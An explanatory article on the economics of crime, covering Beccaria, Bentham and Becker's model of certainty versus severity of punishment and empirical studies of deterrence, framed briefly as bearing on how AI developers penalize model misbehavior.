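# The economics of crime: certainty and severity of punishment, and what they imply for penalizing AI misbehavior

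## Offending as a choice under risk

The economics of crime is the study of law-breaking as a choice. A person who might break a rule could gain from it but risks a penalty, and economists ask how the number of offenses changes with the size of the gain, the chance of being penalized and the severity of the penalty. They apply the same analysis to theft, tax evasion, pollution and illegal parking. The central practical question is whether an enforcer with a fixed budget prevents more violations by spending it on catching more violators or on punishing more harshly the ones it already catches. Developers of AI systems now face a version of that question, since they can train a model against misbehavior by detecting more of it or by imposing heavier penalties on what they detect.

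The economist Gary Becker began thinking about crime in the 1960s, when he was late for a student's oral examination at Columbia University and had to choose between paying for a parking lot and parking illegally on the street. As Becker (1992) recalled in his Nobel lecture, *The Economic Way of Looking at Life*, he estimated the chance of a ticket, weighed that and the size of the fine against the price of the lot, and parked on the street. He did not get a ticket. As he walked to the examination room, it occurred to him that the city had probably made a similar calculation when deciding how often to inspect parked cars and how much to fine their owners. He began the examination by asking the student to work out the best behavior for both drivers and the city.

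### Beccaria and Bentham

Becker credited Cesare Beccaria and Jeremy Bentham with pioneering this approach, and researchers still use terms that go back to them. In *Deterrence*, the criminologist Nagin defines certainty as the probability that a legal sanction follows a crime. Severity is how onerous the sanction is, and celerity, or immediacy, is how soon it comes.

Beccaria wrote *Of Crimes and Punishments* at 25, and it appeared in Italian in 1764 (Harcourt, 2013, *Beccaria's On Crimes and Punishments*). He held that the certainty of punishment prevents crime more effectively than its severity. He reasoned that people dread even a small evil when they see no way to avoid it, while the hope of escape weakens their fear of a large one, especially if they have seen others go unpunished. He thought a penalty should be just harsh enough that the harm to the offender exceeds the expected gain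 from the crime, after allowing for how certain the punishment is and for the loss of the gain itself. He called anything harsher tyrannical. He also thought cruel punishments lose their effect over time, writing that after a century of them, the wheel on which executioners broke the condemned would frighten people no more than prison once had.

Beccaria based his case for celerity, or prompt punishment, on how the mind links ideas. If the penalty follows quickly, people who think of the crime's advantage will also think of the punishment. Spectators of a delayed punishment see a terrible event that seems to have little to do with the crime.

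Bentham, an English philosopher writing a generation later, turned these considerations into numbered rules in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*. The first rule requires the punishment to outweigh the profit of the offense, since otherwise the offender suffers without anyone being protected. But the profit usually arrives sooner and more surely than the punishment, or at least the offender thinks so. Bentham therefore added that a punishment must be more severe the less certain it is, and more severe again the further it falls short in "proximity", his word for celerity. Where detection is rare and the offense habitual, as with counterfeiting coin, he wanted the penalty to cover the profit of earlier undetected offenses too. Under another rule, the law should punish the greater of two crimes enough that a person choosing between them would prefer the lesser, an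 incentive economists call marginal deterrence.

Bentham's rules allow a legislator to make up for poor detection with heavier penalties, but Beccaria's remark about hope implies that these are a poor substitute, because people largely disregard a penalty they expect to escape. The two also disagreed about how much offenders calculate. Bentham rejected the objection that people moved by passion do not calculate. He answered that everyone does, some less exactly than others, and that people calculate most when they want money, the motive he thought society had most to fear. Beccaria accepted more of the objection, since he thought that great crimes usually come from sudden passion and that the people who commit them regard the penalty as remote and improbable.

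### Becker's model

Becker published his own account in 1968, in an essay reprinted six years later as Becker (1974), *Crime and Punishment*. It starts from the ordinary economic theory of choice. Utility is a number for how much a person values an outcome, and expected utility is the average over the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. A person commits an offense if its expected utility exceeds the utility of spending the same time and resources on something else. For the offense itself Becker wrote

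EU = pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y)

where

- EU is the expected utility of committing the offense;
- p is the probability of conviction, and therefore of punishment, since in this simple version every conviction brings the penalty;
- Y is the offender's income from the offense, "monetary plus psychic", so that it includes excitement or revenge as well as cash;
- f is the punishment, stated as the amount of money whose loss would be equally bad;
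- U is the function that converts an amount of money into utility for this particular person.

The first term applies if a court convicts the offender, who then has Y and loses f. The second applies if the offender is not convicted, which has probability 1 − p. Because a convicted offender still has Y in the formula, f must include the value of any loot the police take back. For a fine, f is easy to measure. For a prison term, it is the earnings the prisoner forgoes plus the value he places on his lost freedom and consumption, so the same sentence is a heavier punishment for someone who could earn more outside prison.

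In *The Deterrent Effect of Imprisonment*, Durlauf and Nagin (2009) reduce the choice of whether to commit a crime to three possible outcomes: no crime, crime with punishment, and crime without punishment. Committing the crime is then a gamble between the last two.

Becker's assumptions about offenders were modest. He wrote that some people become criminals because their benefits and costs differ from other people's, and that their basic motivation need not differ. He was rejecting the view, which he remembered as dominant in the 1950s and 1960s, that mental illness and social oppression cause crime. He expressly did not assume perfect knowledge or "lightning-fast calculation". He also did not assume that offenders, or anyone else, care only about money. In his Nobel lecture he acknowledged that moral scruples stop many people from committing profitable crimes that nobody would detect. The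 formula can include such scruples as a negative psychic part of Y.

Because Y may include any satisfaction or disgust, the formula can accommodate almost any single decision after the fact, so it can be tested only through what it implies about changes. With everything else held constant, a rise in p or in f should reduce offenses. Becker pointed out that this does little to set the model apart, since practically every theory of crime implies the same, including those that trace crime to family upbringing or disenchantment with society. The model's more distinctive implications concern how the effect of p compares with the effect of f.

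A risk-neutral person values a gamble at exactly its average outcome, so we can drop U from the formula and work in dollars. Suppose an offense brings in $1,000, the chance of conviction is 10 percent and the fine is $5,000. If he offends, he has a 10 percent chance of a net loss of $4,000 and a 90 percent chance of gaining $1,000, for an average gain of $500. He will do so unless he could gain more by spending his time another way. The enforcer can deter him by raising the chance of conviction or the fine.

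| Policy | p | f | Expected sanction (p × f) | Expected gain from offending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.10 | $5,000 | $500 | +$500 |
| More convictions | 0.25 | $5,000 | $1,250 | −$250 |
| Heavier fine | 0.10 | $12,500 | $1,250 | −$250 |

In the simplest form of the model, only the expected sanction, the probability of punishment multiplied by the fine, matters to a risk-neutral person. Certainty and severity are therefore perfect substitutes, so multiplying the probability by two and a half has the same effect as multiplying the fine by two and a half. The offense stops paying once the expected sanction exceeds $1,000, which takes a fine above $10,000 when the probability is 0.1 and above $100,000 when it is 0.01. This matches Bentham's rule that punishment must increase in magnitude as it becomes less certain.

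In the example, better-paid honest work could also prevent the offense without changing the penalty. Becker compares offending with the best alternative use of the offender's time, so if the same hours of honest work would pay $600, the original 10 percent chance of a $5,000 fine would be enough to deter it.

Certainty and severity of punishment are perfect substitutes only if offenders are risk-neutral. Becker showed that people who like or dislike risk respond more strongly to one than to the other. The data also count against perfect substitution. In *Criminal Deterrence*, a review of the economic research, Chalfin and McCrary (2017) found considerable evidence that crime responds to police and far less that it responds to the severity of sanctions. Durlauf and Nagin argue that such results are a reason to change the model's assumptions about beliefs and preferences, but that crime can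 still be treated as a choice.

### From one decision to a crime rate

The effect of a penalty on the total number of offenses, which is what an enforcer cares about, depends on how many people are close to indifferent between offending and not. Suppose a large group of risk-neutral people have possible gains from an offense spread evenly between zero and $2,000, and have no better use for their time. With an expected sanction of $500, everyone who stands to gain more than that offends, which is 75 percent of the group. Raising the expected sanction by 1 percent, to $505, lowers the share to 74.75 percent. Only people with gains between $500 and $505 change their behavior, because those with larger gains still offend and those with smaller gains were already deterred.

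Economists report such responses as elasticities, the percentage change in offenses when a cause, such as the chance of arrest or the length of a sentence, rises by 1 percent. In the example, offenses fall by a third of 1 percent, so the elasticity is about −0.33, whether the enforcer raised p or f. Because elasticities use percentages, economists can use them to compare the effects of things measured in different units, such as police patrols and years in prison. Elasticities don't measure cost, though, which matters as much as the response to an enforcer with a fixed budget. Two policies with equal elasticities can cost very different amounts.

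Nagin points out that p, the certainty of punishment, is the product of a series of probabilities, such as the probability that the police apprehend the offender and the probability that a court convicts after apprehension. Published figures usually describe only one of these probabilities. American police cleared 47.4 percent of reported violent crimes in 2025, WYDaily (2026) reported, either by an arrest or by "exceptional means", which covers cases where the police have identified the offender but something such as his death prevents an arrest. That is a rate of detection, and the chance of punishment is lower. If victims reported half of all such crimes and courts convicted in 60 percent of the cleared cases (both numbers are invented for illustration), the probability of conviction per offense would be 0.5 × 0.474 × 0.6, or about 14 percent.

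The links can differ in their effect because some of them harm the offender directly. After an arrest, a person may lose a job or the regard of friends and family, whatever the court decides later. Becker noted in passing that one could add the costs of arrests and trials that end without a conviction. Suppose the chance of arrest is 20 percent and the chance of conviction after arrest is 50 percent, which leaves p at 10 percent, and an arrest by itself costs the offender $1,000. His expected gain is then $1,000 − $200 − $500 = $300. Raising the chance of arrest by a tenth lowers this gain by $70, since both the cost of arrest and the fine become more likely. Raising either the chance of conviction after arrest or the fine by a tenth lowers it by $50. Even a risk-neutral offender would thus respond most to the chance of arrest.

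### What else a penalty does to crime

Suppose a legislature lengthens the sentence for burglary and burglaries fall. Some people may have decided against burglary because they expected the longer sentence. This is deterrence, which criminologists often call general deterrence, and it is the only possible cause of the fall that Becker's formula describes. A longer sentence also prevents burglaries by keeping burglars in prison longer, where they cannot break into houses. This effect, called incapacitation, would occur even if no burglar had heard of the new law.

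Criminologists call the effect of being punished on later offending specific deterrence, but Nagin distrusts the label because the experience may increase offending as well as reduce it. His review with two colleagues concluded that imprisonment, compared with sanctions outside prison, has no effect on later crime or slightly increases it. This average may hide differences between people. In *Heterogeneous Impacts of Sentencing Decisions*, Jordan, Karger and Neal (2022) used the random assignment of cases to judges to study 70,581 felony cases filed in Chicago between 1990 and 2007. In cases on the borderline between prison and a lighter sentence, prison produced large and lasting reductions in new charges against first offenders, but it kept repeat offenders from offending only for a time.

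The effect of having a sanction at all is different from the effect of adding to an existing one. Nagin illustrates this with two curves that relate crime to sentence length. Both start at the same crime rate with no sentence and pass through the same lower rate at the current sentence, but one is a straight line, while the other drops steeply at first and then flattens. As a hypothetical example, there might be 100 crimes with no sentence and 60 with a five-year sentence. On the straight line, each year prevents 8 crimes, so a sixth year reduces the total to 52. On the bent curve, the first year or two may account for nearly all of the 40-crime reduction, and a sixth year might reduce the total only to 59.

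The present sentence prevents 40 crimes on either curve, so comparing the current law with no law at all could not show which curve is right. Since nobody proposes a sentence of zero for serious crimes, a legislature needs to know the effect of the sixth year.

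## Why the model favors rare, heavy penalties, and what limits the argument

Whether to add a sixth year to a burglar's prison sentence depends on its cost as well as on how much crime it prevents, because the same money could pay for catching more burglars. Becker wrote his 1968 essay mainly to find the best combination of how many offenders to catch and how severely to punish them. He knew it sounded strange to ask how many offenses society should permit and how many offenders it should leave unpunished.

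### The cost of crime and of fighting it

Becker assumed that society wants to make its total loss from crime as small as possible. In the version of the model he used most, the loss is

L = D(O) + C(p, O) + bpfO

where O is the number of offenses, p is again the probability of conviction, and f is the punishment, measured in money.

- D(O) is the net damage from crime, meaning the harm to victims and others minus whatever the offenders gain.
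- C(p, O) is the cost of police and courts. It rises with p, since convicting a larger share of offenders takes more work, and with O, since more offenses mean more cases. In 1965 the United States spent more than $3 billion on police and courts, including about $500 for each reported major felony.
- bpfO is the cost of the punishments themselves. The number of punished offenses is pO, and each punishment costs the offender f. The coefficient b converts the offender's cost into a cost to society as a whole. For fines b is about zero, because the public receives what the offender pays. For prison b is above 1, because the prisoner suffers and taxpayers also pay for guards, buildings and food.

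With 1,000 offenses, a 10 percent chance of conviction, a sentence as bad as losing $5,000 and b equal to 1.5, the last term comes to $750,000.

Subtracting the offenders' gains in D(O) is contentious. In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, Stigler (1974) asked what evidence there was that society places any value on the satisfaction someone gets from murder, rape or arson. But the argument for heavy penalties does not depend on the answer, because it holds the number of offenses fixed.

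### The argument for heavy penalties

Suppose offenders are risk-neutral, so they respond only to the expected sanction, pf. In an example from *Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell 1998), the enforcer raises a fine from $4,000 to $10,000 and lowers the chance of detection from 25 to 10 percent, which keeps the expected fine at $1,000. People commit as many offenses as before, so D(O) stays the same. Since pf and O are unchanged, so is bpfO, whatever the value of b. But C(p, O) falls because the enforcer needs fewer police officers and trials, so the total loss is smaller.

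The enforcer can keep raising the penalty f and lowering its probability p. Posner (1985), in *An Economic Theory of the Criminal Law*, noted that a $1 million fine with a probability of 0.001 also has an expected value of $1,000. Switching to a heavier penalty saves money whenever one is available, so p should fall toward zero while f rises without limit. In 1973, the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm summed up this policy as hanging offenders with probability zero.

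The same reasoning applies to prison. Posner compared a five-year term imposed with probability 0.2 to a ten-year term imposed with probability 0.1. The second policy imprisons half as many people for twice as long, so prison costs stay the same. The state may spend more on each trial because the stakes are higher, but it holds half as many trials.

Becker thought this saving might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries combined harsh punishments with low chances of conviction. Governments were under steady pressure to keep police budgets low and could make up for the fewer convictions with severe sentences. Posner added that England before the nineteenth century had no organized police force and prescribed death for every serious crime.

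### How attitudes to risk change the result

Becker showed that raising p by some percentage deters more than raising f by the same percentage if, and only if, offenders prefer risk. His proof starts from the formula for expected utility. Raising p by 1 percent makes the offender slightly more likely to lose the whole of f, which lowers his expected utility by

0.01 × p × [U(Y) − U(Y − f)].

Raising f by 1 percent takes a little more from an offender who has already lost f. If U′ is the utility of one additional dollar, this lowers his expected utility by about

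0.01 × p × f × U′(Y − f).

Dividing both expressions by 0.01pf leaves [U(Y) − U(Y − f)]/f, the average utility of the dollars the penalty takes away, and U′(Y − f), the utility of the next dollar he would lose. A risk-averse person values a dollar more when he has fewer of them, so the next dollar is worth more than the average and severity has the larger effect. For someone who prefers risk, a dollar is worth less when he has fewer of them, so the average is higher and certainty has the larger effect.

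Suppose an offender will have $10,000 in total if he escapes punishment, and faces a 20 percent chance of a $6,400 fine. The enforcer can raise either the probability or the fine by half. The offender's utility might be the square root of his money if he is risk-averse, or the square if he is risk-preferring. The square root is concave, meaning it flattens as money increases, while the square is convex, meaning it steepens.

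| Policy | p | f | Average money | Expected utility, U = √money | Expected utility, U = (money/1,000)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.20 | $6,400 | $8,720 | 92.0 | 82.6 |
| More convictions | 0.30 | $6,400 | $8,080 | 88.0 | 73.9 |
| Heavier fine | 0.20 | $9,600 | $8,080 | 84.0 | 80.0 |

Both policies cost an offender the same amount on average, but the heavier fine would leave him with only $400 if convicted. That matters a great deal to the risk-averse offender and little to the other, who still has an 80 percent chance of keeping everything.

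Judges and others with experience of the courts generally believed that certainty deters more than severity, and two early studies of seven American felonies usually found the same. Becker inferred that offenders prefer risk, at least over the range of punishments they face. This gave him a reason for moderate penalties. If offenders respond more to p than to f, lowering p and raising f in proportion increases crime, and the enforcer has to weigh the extra damage against the savings on police. Becker showed that when punishment is costly to society, the best values of p and f lie in the range where offenders prefer risk.

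Many economists found the inference disturbing, because it implies that offenders differ from law-abiding people, who tend to avoid risk. Mungan and Klick (2014), in *Forfeiture of Illegal Gains, Attempts, and Implied Risk Preferences*, showed that it need not follow. Suppose a thief steals $1,000 and has a 10 percent chance of conviction, in which case he must return the money and pay a $5,000 fine. If he is risk-neutral, his expected gain is $1,000 − $100 − $500 = $400. Raising the chance of conviction by a tenth lowers this gain by $60, because he is more likely to lose both the loot and the fine. Raising the fine by a tenth lowers it by only $50. A risk-neutral thief therefore responds more to certainty than to severity, and so would a slightly risk-averse one. Becker's f includes any loot the thief must return, but raising the fine does not raise the value of the loot.

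Mungan and Klick (2016) later listed other possible explanations for why offenders respond more to certainty than to severity in *Identifying Criminals' Risk Preferences*. A conviction carries a stigma however short the sentence is. Some offenders cannot pay a larger fine, so only the chance of conviction matters to them, and some care little about years in prison that lie far in the future. Police who catch more robbers in the act also stop more robberies from succeeding. Since any of these could make a risk-averse person respond more to certainty, researchers cannot infer a taste for risk from that response alone. The response is also in some dispute, as a 2012 experiment by Friesen found a stronger response to severity.

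### Limited wealth and costly prisons

Offenders cannot pay more than they own, so their wealth limits the fine. If an offender has $20,000 and the enforcer wants an expected fine of $1,000, the probability of a fine cannot go below 5 percent. The argument for rare, heavy penalties still holds within this limit. For risk-neutral offenders, the best fine is the offender's entire wealth, a result that Polinsky and Shavell credited to Becker in *Optimal use of fines and imprisonment* (1984).

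Polinsky and Shavell found that the probability of detection should be slightly lower than the one that makes the expected fine equal to the harm. Lowering it slightly from that point saves enforcement costs, and society loses almost nothing because the additional offenders gain almost as much as the harm they cause.

Most criminals can pay only small fines. Posner pointed out that collecting a fine in installments works poorly, because it reduces what the offender keeps from honest work and so makes crime more attractive. The state therefore turns to prison, which is expensive. Polinsky and Shavell recommend imposing the largest fine an offender can pay before adding any prison time, since a larger fine with a shorter sentence can deter as well as a smaller fine with a longer one, at a lower cost.

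The expense of prison does not by itself defeat the argument for long sentences. Posner compares a five-year sentence imposed with probability 0.2 to a ten-year sentence imposed with probability 0.1, and the expected prison time per offense is one year under both. But he assumes in effect that ten years are twice as bad as five. Suppose they are only one and a half times as bad, because the shame and shock come mostly in the first years, or because distant years matter less to the offender. If the state doubles the sentence, it can then lower the probability only to about 0.133 without weakening deterrence. Expected prison time per offense rises to 1.33 years, and the added cost may exceed the savings on police, so the best sentence may be well short of the maximum. If instead each year is harder to bear than the last, the probability can fall by more than half, and the case for long sentences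 becomes stronger.

### Risk aversion and mistaken punishment

Becker thought that risk aversion strengthened the case for heavy fines, since a risk-averse offender responds more to the size of the fine than to the probability of punishment. In the square-root example, a $9,600 fine imposed with probability 0.1 deters as well as a $6,400 fine imposed with probability 0.2, because both give the offender an expected utility of 92. The enforcer could therefore raise the fine by half and halve the probability without causing more crime.

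Polinsky and Shavell (1979), in *The Optimal Tradeoff Between the Probability and Magnitude of Fines*, found a cost that Becker's loss function leaves out, which is the risk that fines impose on risk-averse offenders. Suppose that halving the probability of a fine and raising its size lowers the average amount collected per offense from $1,280 to $960. The public receives $320 less, but the offender is no better off, because the extra risk is as bad for him as losing $320. If halving the probability saves less than $320 per offense, the heavier fine makes society worse off. The best fine can therefore be below what offenders are able to pay, which overturns Becker's result for fines.

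The objection about risk matters most for rules such as parking restrictions, which ordinary people sometimes have good reason to break. If a penalty deters everyone and courts make no mistakes, nobody pays it or bears the risk of paying it, so the largest fine is best again.

Courts make mistakes, which weaken deterrence. Suppose a tax agency audits 10 percent of taxpayers, misses a fifth of the cheats it audits, wrongly penalizes a tenth of the honest people it audits, and imposes a $10,000 fine. A cheat expects to pay $800 and an honest person $100, so cheating adds $700 to the expected fine, instead of the $1,000 it would add without errors. Stigler counted weaker deterrence among the harms of convicting innocent people.

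If taxpayers are risk-neutral, however, the case for the largest fine still holds despite mistakes. The agency could double the fine and halve the audits, and cheating would still add $700 to a taxpayer's expected fine. Mistakes become a serious objection when people are risk-averse. This change would give each honest taxpayer a 0.5 percent chance of losing $20,000 instead of a 1 percent chance of losing $10,000, which is worse for a risk-averse person. Since honest people usually far outnumber violators, Polinsky and Shavell concluded that protecting them from this risk can justify a much lower fine.

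People may also give up useful activities to avoid breaking a rule by mistake or accident. Posner wrote that if the penalty for carelessly injuring someone with a car were death, people would drive too slowly or not at all.

### Lesser crimes and reluctant courts

If every crime carries the maximum penalty, marginal deterrence, the incentive to choose a lesser crime, disappears. Stigler, who introduced the term, observed that a thief who would lose his hand for taking $5 might as well take $5,000. To preserve this incentive, penalties must rise with the harm, so only the worst crimes can carry the maximum. This objection therefore defeats the argument for maximum penalties for lesser crimes, but not for the worst ones.

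Posner doubted that marginal deterrence should count for much. A harsher penalty for robbery gives robbers more reason to kill witnesses, but it also reduces the number of robberies. If it cuts robberies from 1,000 to 400 and raises the share that end in murder from 1 to 2 percent, murders fall from 10 to 8. The state can also preserve some marginal deterrence by searching harder for robbers who kill, even if all robbers face the same sentence.

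But the state cannot always set a separate probability for each offense. The same patrol may notice littering, speeding and drunk driving, so one probability applies to all of them. Suppose that probability is 10 percent and nobody can pay more than $10,000. An act that does $1,000 of harm needs the full $10,000 fine, while one that does $100 of harm needs only $1,000. The state could raise the smaller fine to $10,000 and cut patrols by nine-tenths, which would deter the minor offense as well as before. But the fine for the serious offense is already at the maximum, so its expected fine would fall from $1,000 to $100. Minor offenses should therefore carry moderate fines even when everyone is risk-neutral.

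The argument also assumes that the enforcer can raise f without affecting p. Becker recognized that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very severe, and noted that English courts seldom carried out the death penalty for lesser crimes. Suppose juries convict 60 percent of guilty defendants who face five years in prison but only 25 percent of those who face ten. Doubling the sentence would reduce the average prison term per guilty defendant from 3 years to 2.5. The state could try to restore the conviction rate with better evidence or more arrests, but that would use up the savings that justified the longer sentence. Where courts respond this strongly, the result fails even if offenders are risk-averse. Heavy penalties can also lower p by giving offenders more reason to bribe officials or work to avoid detection.

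### Why extreme penalties are rare

Dhami and al-Nowaihi (2011) named the heavy-penalty result the Becker proposition and formally proved it in *An extension of the Becker proposition to non-expected utility theory*. A fine equal to the gain from the crime divided by p, the probability of punishment, deters anyone who is risk-neutral or risk-averse, however small p is.

Experiments have often contradicted expected utility theory, but Dhami and al-Nowaihi found that the result also holds under the leading alternatives, rank-dependent utility and cumulative prospect theory. Both theories allow people to treat very small probabilities as larger than they are, which would make an unlikely but terrible punishment more frightening. Switching to either theory therefore does not explain why governments avoid extreme penalties.

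The proof requires penalties that can grow without limit, but real penalties cannot. The economist Steven Levitt argued in 2004 that executions in the United States are so rare and slow that they should not deter a rational criminal. Dhami and al-Nowaihi replied that under expected utility theory, a severe enough penalty deters at any positive probability. But Posner had pointed out that people accept modest sums to run very small risks of death. If someone would take a one-in-100,000 risk of death for $100, execution with that probability would deter him only from crimes worth less than $100 to him. Death therefore caps the punishment for such a person, and Levitt's argument holds.

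In earlier work, Dhami and al-Nowaihi (2010) called the conflict between the proposition and actual behavior the Becker paradox, and argued that none of the proposed explanations was satisfactory. As evidence from outside criminal law, *Hang 'em with probability zero* lists similar cases involving seat belts, phone use while driving and insurance against unlikely disasters. Bankruptcy, wrongful conviction and reluctant juries might explain why legislatures choose moderate penalties, but they cannot explain why people use their phones while driving despite a small risk of dying.

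He might take it because the call is worth more to him than a tiny risk of death, so examples of this kind are not decisive. Dhami and al-Nowaihi favored another explanation, a variant of prospect theory in which some people ignore very unlikely outcomes. No increase in f would deter such people while p stayed that small, so the enforcer would have to raise p.

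## How researchers isolate the effect of a threat

To learn whether real offenders respond more to likelier or to heavier punishment, researchers have to measure the effect of each on crime. The simplest approach is to compare cities or states that catch different shares of their criminals or impose different sentences, but these comparisons are misleading for several reasons.

### Why comparing places misleads

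In the late 1990s, Newark had four times Omaha's rate of violent crime and twice as many police per resident. Levitt (1998), in *The Economics of Crime and the Criminal Justice System*, thought this was probably because high crime leads cities to hire more police, not because police cause crime. This reverse causation hides whatever crime the police prevent. Researchers who run a plain regression, which estimates how much one quantity changes with another, typically find that police have little effect on crime or even appear to increase it, according to Marginal Revolution's *Are U.S. Cities Underpoliced?* (2017).

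Reverse causation can also make deterrence look stronger than it is. Nagin (1998), in *Criminal Deterrence Research at the Outset of the Twenty-First Century*, noted that rising crime may overwhelm the criminal justice system. If detectives have time to solve only 200 burglaries a year, a rise from 1,000 burglaries to 2,000 cuts the share they solve from 20 to 10 percent. A researcher would then see more burglary where the chance of arrest is lower, even if no burglar had considered the risk.

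Incapacitation adds to the confusion, because locking up more burglars reduces burglary even if the threat of prison deters nobody.

Errors in the crime count cause a less obvious problem. Researchers often measure certainty as arrests, or prison admissions, per recorded crime, so recorded crime is both the denominator of certainty and the numerator of the crime rate. In the following invented example, two towns have the same number of burglaries and arrests, but police in Town B fail to record a fifth of the burglaries.

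| | Town A | Town B |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Actual burglaries | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Recorded burglaries | 1,000 | 800 |
| Arrests | 200 | 200 |
| Recorded burglaries per 1,000 residents | 10 | 8 |
| Arrests per recorded burglary | 20% | 25% |

The towns differ only in their record-keeping, but Town B appears to have a 25 percent higher chance of arrest and 20 percent less burglary. Someone comparing the towns would conclude that arrests deter burglars.

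Levitt (1995), in *Why Do Increased Arrest Rates Appear to Reduce Crime*, concluded that measurement error does not explain the link between arrest rates and crime. He then tried to separate deterrence from incapacitation by looking at how arrests for one crime affect other crimes. If burglary arrests work by locking up burglars who also steal cars, car theft should fall too. If they work by frightening burglars, some burglars should switch to stealing cars, and car theft should rise. Levitt found that deterrence mattered more than incapacitation, particularly for property crimes.

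Levitt's test assumes that offenders judge the risk of each crime separately. Nagin pointed out that nobody knew whether they do, or whether they have only a general impression of how effective the police are. If they have only a general impression, a crackdown on burglary would also deter car thieves, and Levitt would have mistaken that deterrence for incapacitation.

### The early studies of American states

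The economist Isaac Ehrlich published the best-known early study in 1973. He compared crime rates across states, using prison admissions per reported crime as his measure of certainty and the median time served as his measure of severity. According to Durlauf and Nagin, studies of this kind consistently found less crime where punishment was more certain, but generally no systematic relationship between crime and severity. Researchers concluded from these results that making punishment more certain deters crime but making it more severe does not.

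Errors in the crime count alone could have produced this pattern. If a state fails to record some of its crimes, its punishments look more certain than they are, but the median time served stays the same. The error therefore makes certainty, but not severity, falsely appear to reduce crime.

In 1978 a National Academy of Sciences panel reported on this research, with Nagin as a co-author. That year Nagin, partly with the economist Franklin Fisher, also explained in detail the problems of reverse causation and the shared crime count. Some researchers had tried to get around reverse causation by finding something that affects punishment but has no other connection to crime. They tried factors such as the share of young men in the population and average years of schooling, which could easily affect crime directly. The panel concluded only that the evidence favored deterrence more than it favored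 the absence of deterrence.

In the 1990s researchers began following states over time, which let them account for lasting differences between states. But most used the imprisonment rate, the number of prisoners per resident, instead of measuring certainty and severity separately. A 2007 review by John Donohue covered six such studies, all of which linked higher imprisonment to less crime. Their elasticities ranged from about zero at the prison populations of the time to −0.4.

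Durlauf and Nagin objected that a legislature does not set the number of prisoners, which depends on how many crimes people commit, how likely each is to lead to prison and how long the sentences are. A state with 1,000 crimes a year has about 200 prisoners at any time if each crime has a 10 percent chance of leading to a two-year sentence, or a 20 percent chance of leading to a one-year sentence. A researcher who knows only the number of prisoners cannot tell these policies apart. As American prisons filled up, about half of the growth in imprisonment for five serious crimes combined came from a higher chance of prison after arrest and half from longer terms.

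Increasing punishment can even reduce the number of prisoners. If the state with two-year sentences doubles the chance of prison to 20 percent, and crimes fall from 1,000 to 400 as a result, it has 160 prisoners instead of 200.

To avoid reverse causation, Levitt studied 13 states where lawsuits over overcrowding had affected the whole prison system. In the three years after the final decision, prison populations fell by 14.3 percent relative to the rest of the country, while violent crime rose by 10.2 percent and property crime by 5.5 percent. Since the cases often took a decade or more, their timing may have had little to do with current crime. But the released prisoners may have committed the additional crimes themselves, so his result does not measure how people respond to a threat.

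### Sudden changes in policing

Researchers have since looked for changes in policing or punishment that had causes unrelated to crime. Levitt used elections, because politicians like to appear tough on crime when running for office. Over 25 years, police forces in large American cities grew by an average of 2 percent in years with a mayoral election and did not grow in years without elections. If elections affect crime only through police hiring, researchers can attribute any unusual change in crime around elections to the police. Levitt's other estimates had linked more police to more crime, but when he used elections, he found that police reduce crime.

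A 2 percent change in police is small compared with everything else that affects crime, so this design gives imprecise estimates. After the economist Justin McCrary corrected Levitt's calculations in 2002, the estimates for murder were consistent with anything from a 7 percent fall to a 1 percent rise for each 1 percent increase in police.

Terror alerts cause larger and more sudden changes in police presence, for reasons unrelated to ordinary crime. Jonathan Klick and Alexander Tabarrok found less crime during the alerts. The alerts were too short for extra arrests to put many more people in jail, so most of the drop was probably due to deterrence. Durlauf and Nagin warned against assuming that a permanent increase in police would reduce crime as much, because criminals may have waited for the alert to end. Another reason for caution is that the initial effect of police crackdowns and drunk-driving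 laws usually starts to fade while they are still in force, a conclusion Nagin found to be consistent across reviews.

### Birthdays and borderline convictions

Researchers can isolate the effect of a threat when the law treats nearly identical people differently. In Florida, a person who commits a felony just after turning 18 faces the adult courts, which punish more severely than the juvenile courts. Lee and McCrary (2009), in *The Deterrence Effect of Prison*, looked for a sudden drop in felony arrests at that birthday. Little else about a person changes in the same week, so a drop would be good evidence of deterrence. They followed each young person only until his first arrest after turning 17, so a drop could not come from people being locked up after that arrest (incapacitation).

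They estimated a decline of only 2 percent in the odds of offending and could rule out a decline of 11 percent or more. The result may not hold everywhere. In *Do Greater Sanctions Deter Youth Crime?*, Lovett (2018) used the same design in California and estimated that violent crime fell by 10 to 12 percent.

This design cannot separate certainty from severity, because both increase at 18 for most crimes, according to the National Academies' *The Crime Prevention Effects of Incarceration*. The result also depends on whether young people notice the change. Randi Hjalmarsson used a survey that asked young men how likely they would be to go to jail if arrested for stealing a car. Their average estimate rose by only 5.2 percentage points when they reached the age of majority. A small drop in crime may therefore mean that young people saw little change in the threat, rather than that they ignore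 threats.

Other researchers have compared people on either side of a legal line between offenses. Under California's three-strikes law, a person with two convictions for serious or violent felonies, known as strikes, faced at least 25 years in prison for another felony. Eric Helland and Tabarrok compared people with two strikes to people who had been tried for a second strike but convicted of a lesser offense. If chance largely decided which conviction they received, the groups differed only in the sentence they would face next time. Because Helland and Tabarrok followed both groups after release, they could study the effect of severity separately from that of incapacitation.

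The two-strike group had fewer new arrests. But Roodman (2017), in *Deterrence Is De Minimis*, reanalyzed the data and found that this group already had fewer arrests before the comparison began, an average of 7.57 against 8.53 for the other group, so its members may have been less active criminals.

### Extra prison time that starts later

Kessler and Levitt, in *Using Sentence Enhancements to Distinguish between Deterrence and Incapacitation*, took a different approach to studying severity. A sentence enhancement adds time to an ordinary prison term, for example because the offender has earlier convictions. Suppose a repeat burglar would normally serve three years and a new law adds five. He would be in prison for the first three years with or without the law, so the law cannot yet prevent any burglaries by confining him. If burglary falls during those three years, the longer sentence must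 have deterred people.

They applied this reasoning to Proposition 8, a measure California voters passed in June 1982 that lengthened sentences for repeat offenders convicted of certain serious crimes. In their working paper, they estimated that the crimes it covered fell by more than 10 percent in the first year relative to similar crimes. In the published version, they estimated a 4 percent drop that grew to 20 percent within five to seven years. By then, the extra prison terms had begun and incapacitation was contributing to the drop.

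Kessler and Levitt used data only from odd-numbered years. Webster, Doob and Zimring (2006), in *Proposition 8 and Crime Rates in California*, added the even-numbered years and found that crime had peaked in January 1981, well before the vote, and that the decline did not speed up after the vote. They also doubted that the comparison crimes were similar enough to the ones the law covered.

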